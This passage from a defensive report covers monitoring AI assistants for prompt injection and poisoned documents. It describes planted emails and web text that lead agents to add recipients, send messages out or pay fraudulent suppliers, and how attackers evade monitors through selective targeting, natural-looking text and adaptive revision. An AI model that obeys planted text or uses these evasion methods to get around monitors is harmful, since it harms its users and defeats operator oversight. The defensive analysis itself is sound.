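An operator can look for planted content before an employee triggers the attack. Habler and colleagues can include real users' questions in the set their tool runs. An employer could run its 200 most common questions every night and compare the top five results for each with the previous night's. That gives 1,000 results to compare, and if 1% of them change on a typical night, somebody has ten to review. The employer can take the questions from its logs, which gives it an advantage over an attacker who has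 to guess them.

In the invented company, the outsider's email caused 12 harmful events a month. If it arrives at a random time of day, and the nightly check always finds it and leads to its removal, it stays in place for half a day on average. Its expected harm then falls to 12 × (0.5 / 30), or 0.2 events. A real check would miss some emails, and there seem to be no published measurements of how many.

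The employer can also inspect the answers. The personnel department knows the right web address for leave applications, so a simple program can flag any answer that gives a different one. This can catch false information that a text filter would miss. It works less well for planted instructions, because a model that follows them 8% of the time will usually behave normally in a single test. The employer would have to ask 36 times for a 95% chance of seeing the model comply at least once, so it is quicker to look at the retrieved documents.

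Mailboxes are the hardest source to check this way. Running 200 questions in each of 10,000 mailboxes takes two million searches a night, and employees may object to their employer searching their mail. A few decoy mailboxes with publicly listed addresses would require far fewer searches and be less intrusive, and they would catch messages that an attacker sends to everyone.

### Actions that do not fit the request

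The last chance to catch an attack is when the assistant tries to act, by checking whether the action fits the user's request. For example, an employee who asks how many weeks of leave new parents get has given the assistant no reason to email anyone. The second model in Chrome's AI agent makes this kind of check, and Anthropic's automatic reviewer also stops actions at this point.

A monitor that looks only at the order of an agent's steps can flag ordinary work as an attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes such a detector, designed to catch attacks that plant text in an agent's memory. It was tested on harmless sessions with 13 models, in which the memory held only information such as meeting times and contact details. The detector flagged every session in which the agent recalled a stored fact before sending a message,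 and no others. An assistant does this whenever it looks up a meeting time and emails it to a colleague.

The false-alarm rate therefore depended on how often each model checked its memory before writing. An earlier test missed the problem because it measured false alarms on sessions that contained planted text but in which the theft failed. A better monitor would also check the message's contents and recipient, as FIDES does with its labels.

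Standing routines make unusual actions easier to recognize. Suppose a job that summarizes new mail has run n times without ever writing to an outside address. If its runs are independent and the job hasn't changed, the highest rate of such messages that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 runs this is 26%, so an outside message might be something the job does occasionally. After 250 runs it is 1.2%, so the same message deserves attention. A job that runs every few minutes can reach 250 runs in a day, but a one-time request for help planning a year around a new baby has no earlier runs to compare it with.

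Some harmful actions almost exactly match what the user asked for. In Leong's experiment, the user asked for an email and the agent wrote one, but a fake company rule led it to add an extra recipient. Similarly, if an assistant pays the bills every Friday, a payment to a fraudulent supplier looks much like the others. To catch it, the monitor has to compare details such as account numbers, and it will raise a false alarm whenever a real supplier changes banks.

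### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

Khodayari and colleagues found known kinds of planted instructions on about eight web pages per million. Suppose a filter catches 99% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless pages, which is far better than BrowseSafe-Guard's 1.4%. Over a million pages, it raises about eight true alarms and 1,000 false ones. In general, if p is the share of pages with planted instructions, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

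share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here 0.8% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about eight in a million. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which presents TRACE, a detector for planted documents, also warns that when attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber true ones unless the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

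Checking only the pages that an assistant retrieves reduces the work, but it makes each alarm more likely to be correct only if planted text is more common on those pages than on the web as a whole. It may be more common there because attackers want their pages to match people's questions. However, most of the known planted instructions come from website owners who have no particular question in mind, so planted text may be no more common on retrieved pages than elsewhere.

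Every row of the table uses the same filter. The two rows for 10,000 retrieved pages and the last row are invented. The last row counts an alarm only if the assistant then tries to do something consequential, such as sending a message. It assumes that the assistant does so after 2% of pages regardless of any planted instructions, and that it also complies with 8% of planted instructions.

| What the filter checks | Pages with planted instructions | True alarms | False alarms |
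|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million web pages | 8 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 retrieved pages, planted text equally common | 0.08 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 10,000 retrieved pages, planted text 100 times as common | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| The same pages, only when a consequential action follows | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the last row, about four in five alarms are real. The filter doesn't flag most of the planted instructions, but the model would not have followed those anyway. The filter is weak against false information, which can do harm without the assistant taking any consequential action.

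How much false alarms matter depends on how flagged pages are handled. If the assistant skips a flagged page and reads the next one, losing one harmless page in 1,000 matters little. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, 1,000 alarms take 83 hours, and the eight real attacks are easy to overlook. An operator might therefore let the filter drop pages automatically and call in a person only when the assistant is about to act.

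Requiring two different warning signs also reduces false alarms. If 1% of harmless documents look suspicious to a text filter and 1% have newly become top results, only 0.01% will show both signs, provided the signs are independent. Two text filters would help less, since they may react to the same words. However, requiring both signs would miss any attack that shows only one.

### How attackers avoid notice

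Attackers can show their material to only some visitors. APT29 redirected about 10% of the people who came to its compromised sites, so a monitor would need 29 independent visits for a 95% chance of seeing the attack. Repeated visits may not work if the site recognizes the visitor. Alrwais and colleagues found that many watering holes used cookies to avoid attacking the same person twice, because the victims were regular visitors and repeated attacks would have been easier to notice.

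The best response is to inspect what users receive. Eyeson was designed for companies to run on their employees' web traffic. An assistant's operator can similarly save the exact text the model read, since the page may be different if fetched again an hour later.

Attackers can also make planted text look more ordinary. Chang and colleagues found that a filter for unnatural wording could at first detect their tuned texts, but a simple change made the texts look more natural than the real documents. Tests with fixed attacks, such as Liu's, therefore measure how well a filter works against attackers who haven't adapted to it.

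*BrowseSafe++* shows that attacks on the assistants themselves succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them. Instructions found on real pages succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the model. When an automated attacker could revise them after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for five other models. An attacker who plants text in a stranger's mailbox doesn't get this feedback, but they can test and revise the text on their own copy of the same product.

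An attacker usually has to give up some potential harm to hide from monitors. APT29 redirected only 10% of visitors, so it passed up most of the people it could have attacked on any given day. The outsider could send the email about parental leave to 20 of the company's 10,000 employees instead of all of them. The chance that at least one of ten decoy mailboxes among the 10,000 received it would then be only about 2%, but the expected harm would also fall, from 12 events a month to 0.024.
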